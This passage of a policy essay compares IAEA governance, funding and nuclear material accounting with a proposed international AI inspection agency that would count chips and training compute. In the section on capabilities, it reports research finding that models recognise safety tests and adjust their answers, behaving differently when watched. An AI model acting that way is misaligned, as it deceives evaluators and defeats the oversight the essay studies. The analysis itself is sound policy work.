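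The United States and China would probably accept majority votes on technical standards and on breaches by other countries. For inspections of their own laboratories, they would more likely insist on something like the commission that oversaw the New START missile treaty, where the two parties decided everything by consensus. But Russia could stall that commission by not meeting.

Two changes to the IAEA's procedure would make majority voting easier to trust in either setting. The Statute does not bar a Board member from voting on its own case, but an AI agency's rules should. The agency should also publish its inspectors' findings before any government votes. IAEA inspectors report the facts, but the Board decides whether they amount to non-compliance, so India could vote for a finding it disputed while it was seeking a nuclear deal. If an AI agency's technical staff determined whether a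 breach had occurred, governments could still bargain over the consequences but would no longer vote on whether there had been a breach.

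## The Director General, the staff and the budget

The Director General signs the report that the Board uses to judge a suspect state, so governments have fought over who holds the office. They also pay for the inspectors, so they control how many the agency can employ.

### How the Director General gets and keeps the job

Under Article VII of the Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast on the Board. The Statute does not limit reappointment. Six people have held the post since 1957, and the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund held it for twenty years.

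The Director General answers to the Board, but neither he nor his staff may take instructions from any government, and members have agreed not to try to influence them. The Statute has no procedure for dismissing him before his term ends.

The lack of a dismissal procedure may not protect him much. In 2002 the United States sought to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founding treaty has none either. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering war. In April the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstaining. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him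 damages, but he did not get the job back. An AI agency's founding treaty should limit dismissal to listed grounds, such as proven misconduct, and set the majority required.

### Wording, access and intelligence

In November 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei reported on Iran's concealed nuclear work and wrote that there was "no evidence" so far that it had served a weapons programme. John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, called this impossible to believe. ElBaradei had also written that the agency would need time before it could conclude that Iran's programme was wholly peaceful, but governments quoted the phrase "no evidence". He could have described the same facts by writing that inspectors could not yet rule out a weapons programme.

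The Director General also decides whether to request access that a government is likely to refuse. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, asked North Korea for one in 1993. Neither ElBaradei nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, asked Syria for one, although it let inspectors visit the site of its suspected reactor only once, in 2008. A formal refusal puts pressure on the Board to act, so a cautious Director General may prefer to keep asking informally.

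The Director General has the most discretion in handling intelligence, because the IAEA has no spies. The agency buys commercial satellite images and studies published material, but it relies on member states for secret information, and they choose what to share. In 2005 the United States gave the agency documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that described work on a missile warhead. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had seen forged papers about Iraqi uranium purchases two years earlier, and he handled the new material cautiously. He also complained that he was not allowed to give Iran copies of some of the documents he was asking it to explain.

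In November 2011 Amano published an annex of more than a dozen pages on possible weapons work in Iran. It drew on the same documents, information from more than ten states and the agency's own inquiries. Amano had more material than ElBaradei, but the agency had held much of it for years. ElBaradei's critics said he had withheld evidence, while Amano's accused him of presenting American and Israeli intelligence under the agency's name. Both charges are hard to test because outsiders cannot see the file.

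### ElBaradei's third term and Amano's election

The Bush administration tried to prevent ElBaradei from getting a third term in 2005. Before the invasion of Iraq he had told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme there, and the administration now thought him soft on Iran. Officially, it argued that the head of an international organisation should serve no more than two terms, which was a policy of the Geneva Group, made up of the largest contributors to UN bodies.

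*The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him. The administration hoped Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, would stand against him, but Downer declined, and nobody else came forward by the deadline. To block ElBaradei, the United States would have needed 11 other governments to vote with it, and hardly any supported it openly. The United States dropped its objection in June 2005 after he met Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. That October he and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

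The contest to succeed him divided the Board between richer countries, most of which backed Amano, a Japanese diplomat, and developing countries, many of which preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. The first round of voting, in March 2009, produced no winner. On 2 July Amano won by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, which came to 23, and would have needed 24 if the abstaining government had voted against him.

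In late 2010 newspapers published American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had obtained. In one, from October 2009, the US mission in Vienna reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from senior appointments to Iran. He also said he would have to make concessions to developing countries. The cable is a diplomat's account of a private conversation, and Amano, who was about to take office, had reason to flatter the agency's largest contributor. But the remark damaged him whether or not he meant it, because Iran could cite it whenever he reported something unwelcome.

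### Grossi in Ukraine and at the UN

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. That September, Director General Rafael Grossi led a team across the front line to the plant and left some of its members there. The agency has kept staff there ever since. Ten teams had served in turn by September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. No provision of the Statute required him to send people into a war, although the Board later supported him.

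In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, September 2026), former insiders John Carlson and John Tilemann count more than 360 public IAEA reports on the plant. The reports describe drone strikes and lost power lines but usually do not name the side responsible. Many Ukrainians resent this, but if the IAEA had regularly assigned blame, Russia might well have ended the mission, and nobody independent would be reporting from inside the plant.

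Grossi is a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, and he has kept his IAEA post while he campaigns. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly. The candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Grossi could be vetoed by Russia, which occupies the plant in Ukraine, or by the United States or China, the IAEA's two largest contributors.

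On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Council that Iran had a legal obligation to admit inspectors. Russia and China had voted against holding the session, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Three days later the same 15 governments held their seventh straw poll, a secret ballot to test support for the candidates.

In the eighth poll, on 5 November, Grossi came second with nine favourable votes and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026). He stayed second in the ninth but lost a vote, and three permanent members opposed him (Mejor Informado, *Rafael Grossi, segundo en carrera por secretario general de la ONU*). In the tenth, on 30 November, he fell to fourth, with seven votes in favour and eight against, again including three from permanent members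 (ABC Color, *Grynspan continúa al frente de la carrera por la ONU*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11, but two permanent members opposed her. With a month of Guterres's term left, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, was talking of "caretaker or interim options", according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

The ballots do not show who voted which way. *La ONU volvió a fracasar en la elección de su secretario general*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario El Zonda, reports that the White House backs Grossi, while China and Russia want a woman. If so, his firmness towards Iran pleased his main supporter. There is no public sign that he softened a finding to win over anyone else.

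In August, when the United States was withholding dues from the UN, the Director General told an audience in Washington that he did not find this "illogical", though he added that paying was an obligation (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*). The remark was awkward because two months earlier he had warned his own Board that late payments could soon stop the IAEA's work.

An AI agency could avoid much of this by giving its head a single term of six or seven years and barring them from standing for another international post during that term and for a few years afterwards. Ivonne Baki, another candidate for secretary-general, has proposed a single five-year term for that office so that the secretary-general need not worry about re-election. But with a single long term, governments could not reappoint a good Director General, and a poor one would stay longer.

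### The Secretariat

The IAEA employs roughly 2,500 people, including support staff. On 1 June 2025 it had 1,136 regular staff in the Professional grades, which cover inspectors, engineers, lawyers and managers, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Another 199 posts (15%) were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, because the agency had delayed hiring to save money. Over those two years 249 people left regular posts and 175 joined.

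Carlson and Tilemann write that "some 800" inspectors carry out almost 3,000 verification activities a year. That number of inspectors is probably too high, because it would be 70% of all regular Professional staff, while safeguards takes 39% of the operating budget. The figure better fits the whole Safeguards Department, including analysts, technicians and clerks. Other published counts of inspectors are nearer 300 or 400. Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025, which would be about 40 days each for 350 inspectors. They spend the rest of their time on preparation, analysis and writing up.

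The Statute requires the Director General to hire for competence and integrity first, and then to recruit from as many countries as possible. In 2025 the regular Professional staff came from 108 of the 180 member states. A third of the staff were from Western Europe. The staff included 69 French and 62 Austrian nationals, 39 Chinese, 37 Indians, seven Iranians and one Israeli. Subtracting the 29 Canadians from the North American total leaves about 95 Americans. The IAEA also compares each region's share of posts with its share of the budget, and by that measure North America was 31 people short and the Far East was 52 short.

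A government can refuse to accept a particular inspector, which limits the practical benefit of recruiting inspectors of many nationalities. This could be a serious problem for an AI agency, because China might reject American inspectors and the United States might reject Chinese ones, and those two countries have most of the people who understand the largest models.

Few IAEA staff can expect a career there. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and most employees have fixed-term contracts, commonly for up to seven years. This brings in recent experience from national laboratories and regulators, and reduces the risk that inspectors become too friendly with a site's managers. But the agency loses people just as they have learned the job, and an inspector who expects to return to a government post at home may hesitate to offend that government. Over the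 next seven years, the IAEA expects 277 Professionals to retire and 83 to leave when their final contracts end.

Member states supply much of what the agency cannot afford. Sixteen governments have arrangements to sponsor junior professionals, and some also lend "cost-free experts", whose salaries they pay. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna, but it sends many of the dust samples that inspectors collect to laboratories in member states. It divides a sample between at least two of these laboratories without telling them which country the sample came from, so a laboratory that wanted to protect an ally would not know which result to falsify.

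An AI agency could likewise ask national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute to test models for it. Disguising a model's origin would be much harder than disguising a nuclear sample's, because experts who question a model for an hour can often tell which company made it. The agency would have to rely on institutes in rival countries running the same tests.

### What a year of safeguards costs

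The regular budget for 2026, which members fund through compulsory dues, is €442.1 million, with €436.1 million for operations and the rest for capital investment. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) also lists €187.6 million of work that has no regular funding and can go ahead only if governments or other donors volunteer the money.

| Programme | Regular operating budget (€ million) | Unfunded work that needs voluntary money (€ million) |
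|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Nuclear techniques in health, farming and the environment | 48.5 | 28.6 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| Verification (mainly safeguards) | 171.4 | 51.3 |
| Management and administration | 94.6 | 18.6 |
| Running the technical cooperation programme | 31.1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 436.1 | 187.6 |

The agency also expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects, which brings the total to about €759 million. It depends most on donors for its nuclear security work, which helps countries protect their nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. This work gets €7.3 million from the regular budget, and the agency wanted another €43 million in voluntary contributions.

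Staff costs take 74% of the operating budget, so when money is short the agency leaves posts empty. The Secretariat had asked for a rise of 3.8% a year to match prices, but members froze the budget in cash terms, a policy known as zero nominal growth. The G-77 (2026), a large bloc of developing countries, objected in May 2026 that freezing it again in 2027 would amount to another 3.8% cut. If costs rise as the Secretariat forecast, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget. The agency valued the health insurance it owes former staff at €409 million at the end of 2023, nearly a year's regular budget, and has set nothing aside to pay for it.

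In 2025 inspectors worked at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. The regular verification budget was €171.4 million, the same as in 2026, or about €120,000 per site. Adding the voluntary money the agency hoped for in 2026 would raise the average to about €160,000. Both averages include the cost of analysts, laboratories and computers in and around Vienna, and the sites differ widely. An enrichment plant needs frequent visits and permanent cameras, while a university with a few grams of material may see an inspector once in several years.

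An AI agency could be cheap. Inspecting 500 large data centres would cost about €60 million a year if each cost as much to inspect as the average nuclear site. This estimate excludes testing models, which needs rare specialists and a lot of computing power.

AI companies can far outspend the IAEA. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion, implying it spent nearly $9 billion, more than 15 times the IAEA's regular budget. Its costs have risen steeply since. An agency can oversee an industry much larger than itself, as the IAEA does with nuclear power. But a company that can assign 50 lawyers and engineers to a dispute with a dozen inspectors has an advantage that a nuclear operator in a small country does not.

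### Late and withheld payments

The IAEA bases each member's dues on the UN's scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income. It adjusts the scale because its membership differs from the UN's, and it reduces the safeguards portion for some members. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget and China about a fifth. Carlson and Tilemann put the two countries' combined share at 45% and say both have increasingly failed to pay on time.

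In September 2023 Grossi told the Board that members owed more than €200 million and that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries or "for the lights". He thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month. At the end of 2025 members still owed €124.2 million, which the EU called unprecedented. By June 2026 the agency had only enough money to last until mid-August, and more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid that year's dues (EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026)). Inspectors were still working in October, so enough money must have arrived.

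Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that month of limits on American funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, presumably the IAEA and the OPCW. The State Department had identified both as directly serving American security.

Carlson and Tilemann think that the only penalty for not paying, the loss of voting rights, has been enough to prevent long defaults. But a government that always pays a year late keeps its vote, and the agency is permanently short of a year of that government's contributions. The reserve for such gaps, the Working Capital Fund, holds about €15 million, less than two weeks' spending. The Secretariat has been preparing a proposal to enlarge the fund.

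Carlson and Tilemann describe the two largest contributors' late payments as "bullying behaviour". Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General, so he is not a neutral source. The United States has also delayed payments to the UN as a whole, and some of the lateness comes from national budget calendars. Even so, an agency short of cash has a motive to avoid offending the governments that owe it money.

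Voluntary contributions give donors more precise control, because a government can choose which programmes to fund. Carlson and Tilemann say that some governments have deliberately kept the regular budget low and paid separately for what they consider vital. They warn that this can weaken the agency's neutrality and give donors too much influence over its priorities.

### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

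An experienced specialist at the IAEA earns about $120,000 to $150,000 a year, usually untaxed. This compares well with what a nuclear engineer or a national laboratory physicist could earn elsewhere. The agency received an average of 142 applications for each Professional vacancy between 2023 and 2025.

An AI agency would get plenty of applications too, but few from the people it most needs. Someone who can judge whether a company has tested a frontier model properly could usually work for such a company, where senior researchers can earn more than $1 million a year. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

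Britain's AI Security Institute is a more encouraging example. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and has recruited researchers from leading laboratories, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People will accept lower pay for work they think important, particularly if it gives them access to models that outsiders cannot see. But the institute has needed far fewer such people than a worldwide inspectorate would, and it can hire in London without balancing nationalities.

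The founders of an AI agency could also set salaries outside the UN pay scale. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set their own, partly to compete with private finance. Paying 300 specialists $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about a third of the IAEA's regular budget and a small fraction of what one AI company spends. The obstacle would be political, since governments that refused to raise the IAEA's budget in line with inflation would have to approve salaries higher than their own ministers earn.

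Better pay would not remove conflicts of interest. Researchers at AI companies receive much of their income in shares, and an inspector who still held them could lose a lot of money by reporting a breach. The agency would have to make new staff sell their shares, or bar them from working on their former employer and its competitors. The second rule might keep them from working on most of the industry, because few companies build the largest models.

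When IAEA inspectors leave, they mostly return to governments, but staff of an AI agency would often want jobs at companies they had inspected. Banning them from taking such jobs for a year or two would deter recruits unless the agency paid them during the ban. If 50 people left each year, paying each of them $150,000 for a one-year ban would cost $7.5 million a year, which is cheap for an agency whose findings depend on its staff's independence.

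### Whether the largest contributors could starve an AI agency

The United States and China can already bring the IAEA close to insolvency by paying late. Doing so gives them little protection from inspection, since their own facilities are mostly exempt, and both want safeguards to continue in other countries. If an AI agency used the same scale of contributions, the two governments would pay almost half its budget and their companies would receive most of its inspections. Either government could then slow an unwelcome inquiry by paying late, without refusing access or leaving the treaty.

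Industry fees could provide money that does not depend on yearly votes in parliaments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. The IAEA expected to recover only about €1.5 million in 2026 under its safeguards agreements. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported about $115 billion in data centre sales for the financial year ending in January 2025. A 0.5% levy on those sales would have raised about $575 million, more than the IAEA's regular budget.

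The American authorities would collect the levy from Nvidia, and Washington could keep the money as easily as it can withhold dues. A regulator funded by fees may also become protective of the companies that pay them. An international agency could reduce both risks by setting the rate in its founding treaty, so that neither companies nor governments could bargain over it each year.

A large reserve would probably protect the agency better. If members paid two years' costs into a fund before inspections began, a government that stopped paying would see little effect for two years, which would give the others time to make up the shortfall. At the IAEA, members that pay on time already carry part of the burden. Carlson and Tilemann say the two largest contributors exploit the good conduct of Japan, South Korea and Australia. An AI agency's founders would have to raise the reserve at the start,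 when the United States and China most want the treaty to succeed.

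## Choosing what to count

What an agency counts determines how many inspectors it needs and how much they can prove. IAEA inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which suit the job well because a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, nobody can duplicate it, and it disappears only if it burns up in a reactor or slowly decays. An AI agency would have to choose among several things to count, and none of them has all of these properties.

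### The significant quantity

IAEA safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity, which the agency defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. The agency also sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity. The target depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb.

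| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

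The detection targets come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The agency may allow itself more time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity. Even the standard targets are loose for metal, since a well-prepared state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the loss.

Physics only partly determines these numbers. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The agency still uses 8 kg and 25 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the unit as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the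 same, he writes, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and measures all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, usually once a year, staff also measure everything in stock. They then calculate:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

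Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If staff find 570 kg, then 30 kg is unaccounted for.

At an ordinary power reactor, the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero, because staff count whole fuel assemblies. Any other result means somebody has made a mistake or taken something. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero. Powder sticks to the equipment, some plutonium goes out with the waste, and every instrument has an error, so in some years the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

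The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. On 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 30 kg in the example is well within that uncertainty, though it would be enough for nearly four bombs.

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 times the uncertainty). A state would have to take twice that, about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If it took just 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. The yearly balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the theft of material for a single bomb.

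Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed for about this throughput. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT that 246 kg would have to go missing there before inspectors could be 95% sure of a diversion. The plant has still not started commercial operation. Its operator plans to separate the first plutonium in the second half of the 2027 financial year and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). At that rate, a 1% error would still be 32 kg, or four significant quantities.

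Smaller plants have had real shortfalls. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where powder had built up inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring this residue had an error of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group publicized the discrepancy, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement and reduced the figure to less than 10 kg by November 1996. Nobody has shown that any of the plutonium went to a weapon, but inspectors were supposed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month, and this question stayed open for years.

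### What the IAEA adds to accounting

One improvement is to draw up the balance more often, which the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year handles about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, below one significant quantity. But the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is inside pipes and tanks that staff cannot empty every month, which adds error. Frequent balances also do little against a scale that always reads slightly low, because its errors are in the same direction each month and add up to the same 80 kg over the year. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel, leaving about 23 kg.

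Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised plutonium fuel, doubts that near-real-time accounting works as well in practice as its operators claim. In 2001 officials from Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and from Euratom, the European inspectorate, described the plant's system as fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy before any safety instrument raised the alarm, but only eight months after the leak began.

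Accounting remains the IAEA's main method, but where the measurement error exceeds the quantity that matters, the agency also has to watch the material. Inspectors take their own samples and check the operator's instruments, and they use seals, cameras and visits to make sure nobody moves material between measurements. A camera over a store of sealed canisters can reveal that someone has opened one, however small the amount inside.

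### Chips, operations and electricity

Chips are the easiest thing for an AI agency to count. Each is a separate object, and its manufacturer can give it a serial number, so the yearly balance would resemble a reactor's. Opening stock plus deliveries, minus chips sold or scrapped, should equal the number in the racks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry and custody records much like Belfield's, but worldwide. One of the researchers works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

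An AI agency would have to decide where to start counting. The IAEA applies its full procedures only to uranium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, not to ore, and a state can ask it to exempt a few grams used in a sensor. An AI agency could likewise leave out gaming cards and count only data-centre processors above a set speed.

However, a chip count measures only what a data centre could do. A reactor operator who diverts spent fuel still needs months of chemistry and metalwork to make a weapon, but the owner of a data centre that answers customers' questions can start a forbidden training run the same day. Inspectors would need to detect the run before it ended, perhaps within three months, because afterwards the developer could copy the trained model anywhere.

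The agency could instead count the total number of operations used to train a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer this as the trigger for control because it is quantifiable, governments already use it in law, and an agency could act on it before a dangerous ability appeared. They consider memory speed and the connections between chips too complicated for a trigger, though useful for secondary checks. The total would be difficult to verify, since a developer could split a training run between sites or report it as ordinary customer use, and inspectors would need trustworthy logs to find out. The group proposes building limits into the chips, but acknowledges that such hardware is not yet ready.

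Electricity use is helpful to inspectors because the utility company usually keeps its own record of it. An AI inspector could compare a data centre's power use with its declared chips, much as IAEA inspectors already use the power a reactor has produced to estimate how much plutonium its fuel should contain. Power records would not distinguish training from customer use, so electricity would work as a check on other figures and not as the unit to count.

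### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose the agency controls training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI and in President Biden's revoked order. If a run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip sustains 5×10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, then each chip performs about 3.9×10²¹ operations and the run needs about 25,700 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, the run would draw 36 megawatts, as much as a small town.

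A training-compute threshold would be the agency's equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. The comparison breaks down because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has hardly changed since 1945, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a little less than a threefold fall each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed at about fourfold a year in January 2025. A sixfold annual fall, slightly outside Epoch's range, serves here as a pessimistic case.

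| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips for the same result after three years | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,700 | 36 MW |
| 1.8 times | 4,400 | 6 MW |
| 3 times | 950 | 1.3 MW |
| 4 times | 400 | 0.6 MW |
| 6 times | 120 | 0.2 MW |

At the threefold rate, a run that once needed a large data centre would fit in part of an ordinary office building. At the sixfold rate, it would need about as much power as one fast charger for electric cars. If each chip were also 2.5 times as fast, the run would need 380 chips instead of 950. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. For example, 5,000 of the original chips could finish the original run in about 15 months.

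The table probably exaggerates how quickly small groups could catch up. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the main improvements of the past decade on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain Epoch had measured. They concluded that much of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. A secret group with 950 chips might also lack the know-how that large companies keep to themselves. But Epoch's figures stop in 2023 and cover only the main phase of training, so they exclude later gains from further training of finished models. The chip numbers for three years ahead could easily be several times too high or too low.

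Accounting errors also matter more as the unit shrinks. If 1% of the chips in a registry of a million were unaccounted for, those 10,000 chips would be less than half the number needed for a 90-day run today. Three years later, at the threefold rate, they would be enough for ten such runs at once.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that new methods will soon make any fixed limit obsolete, so they want experts to revise it regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. At the threefold annual rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 4×10²⁴ operations in three years. Each reduction would bring in more companies and universities, so every year the agency would face the problem Moore describes for plutonium, where a smaller unit means more inspections and higher costs.

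Whether the agency has to lower the limit depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is an absolute ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, then a model that has it is as dangerous on 950 chips as on 25,700. If a model is dangerous because it is far ahead of everyone else's defences, the limit could stay where it is, because companies with the most chips benefit from the same improvements and remain ahead. An agency worried about both would need a low limit for some models, such as those trained on biological data, and a high one for general models.

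### Why capabilities are harder to inspect

An agency could avoid the problem of efficiency by testing what each model can do, which is what governments fear. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost argues that the comparison with the IAEA fails here. He rates six governance arrangements on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop what they oversee), non-domination (whether the people affected can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether the lowest effective level decides) and institutional resilience.

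Rost rates the IAEA strong on accountability, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. He considers it strained on corrigibility, since states can leave the NPT, and on non-domination, since five countries may keep the weapons that others give up. He argues that AI has nothing comparable to count. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Unlike measuring uranium, judging what a model can do may require an inspector about as capable as the model. He also cites research in which models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and reports that they adjust their answers accordingly.

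The ratings are weak evidence, because Rost designed the framework and scored every case alone, and he offers the patterns only as hypotheses. His point about testing does not depend on them, but it makes the IAEA's position look more secure than it is, because the agency cannot prove absence either. Even its most favourable conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, means only that inspectors have looked at everything available and found no sign to the contrary. The more important difference is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas plutonium does not change when an inspector is present. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore good evidence, but a clean result is much weaker evidence. An agency could use tests to decide which models need stricter controls, but it should not use them to certify that a model is harmless.

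### Whether software can escape the count

The most common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that nobody can weigh software. On 5 October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible. He mentioned the secrecy of advanced work, the large number of users, and how quickly the technology spreads and gets built into other systems.

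The objection is right about finished models. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kg short, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so a material balance would still come to zero the day after a theft. An agency could register models and require companies to guard them, but it could not tell from the number of registered models how many copies existed.

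Advocates of counting compute reply that somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and that training takes large physical facilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years. This reply is convincing for the largest training runs, and it also answers much of Kozyulin's argument, which concerned a comprehensive ban that would have to reach every user. An agency that monitored only the largest training sites could ignore the users, although military secrecy would remain a serious obstacle.

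The reply weakens with time, as the chip calculation shows, and it doesn't cover every way of getting a capable model. A developer can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, and get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. Counting chips is therefore most useful for controlling the first appearance of a new level of capability. It gives other governments and companies perhaps a few years before smaller groups can reach the same level, and less time if the weights leak.

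### Models already released

Counting training compute does not help control models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. The number of chips each holder has still limits how much they can use the model. One server with eight chips can run a large open model for a few people, but running thousands of copies at once, for instance in an automated cyberattack, takes far more hardware. An agency that tracked large clusters might notice use on that scale, though attackers could instead spread the work across rented or hijacked computers in many places.

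Bomb designs have also spread, and the IAEA does not try to count them. The nuclear regime has been able to tolerate this for decades because a government with a design still needs plutonium or uranium. Published weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design, because whoever has them needs only a server. An AI agency's last chance to prevent misuse of such a model is therefore before the developer publishes it. The agency would need the power to require tests and delay a release, which the IAEA's counting rules do not provide.

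## Inspecting declared sites

Once an agency has chosen what to count, its inspectors have to check the count on site. IAEA inspectors mostly visit places that governments have already declared. The basic procedure comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements.

### One reactor, one year

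Suppose a private company runs a power reactor in a state without nuclear weapons and refuels it once a year. Before the first fuel arrives, the state must send the IAEA design information, which covers the plant's location, capacity and layout, and how the operator will account for nuclear material. Inspectors then walk through the plant to check this information. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), they repeat these checks from construction to decommissioning, and inspect storage rooms and areas that people cannot enter while the reactor runs because of radiation.

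The agency uses the design to divide the plant into accounting areas and to agree with the state on "strategic points", where inspectors may take measurements or install equipment. On routine visits, inspectors have access only to those points and to the records.

The state's first inventory report covers all its nuclear material and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the state reports each month's deliveries and shipments within 30 days of the month's end. If it suspects a loss of material, it has 72 hours to tell the agency. Twice a year the agency sends back its own running total so the two can compare figures.

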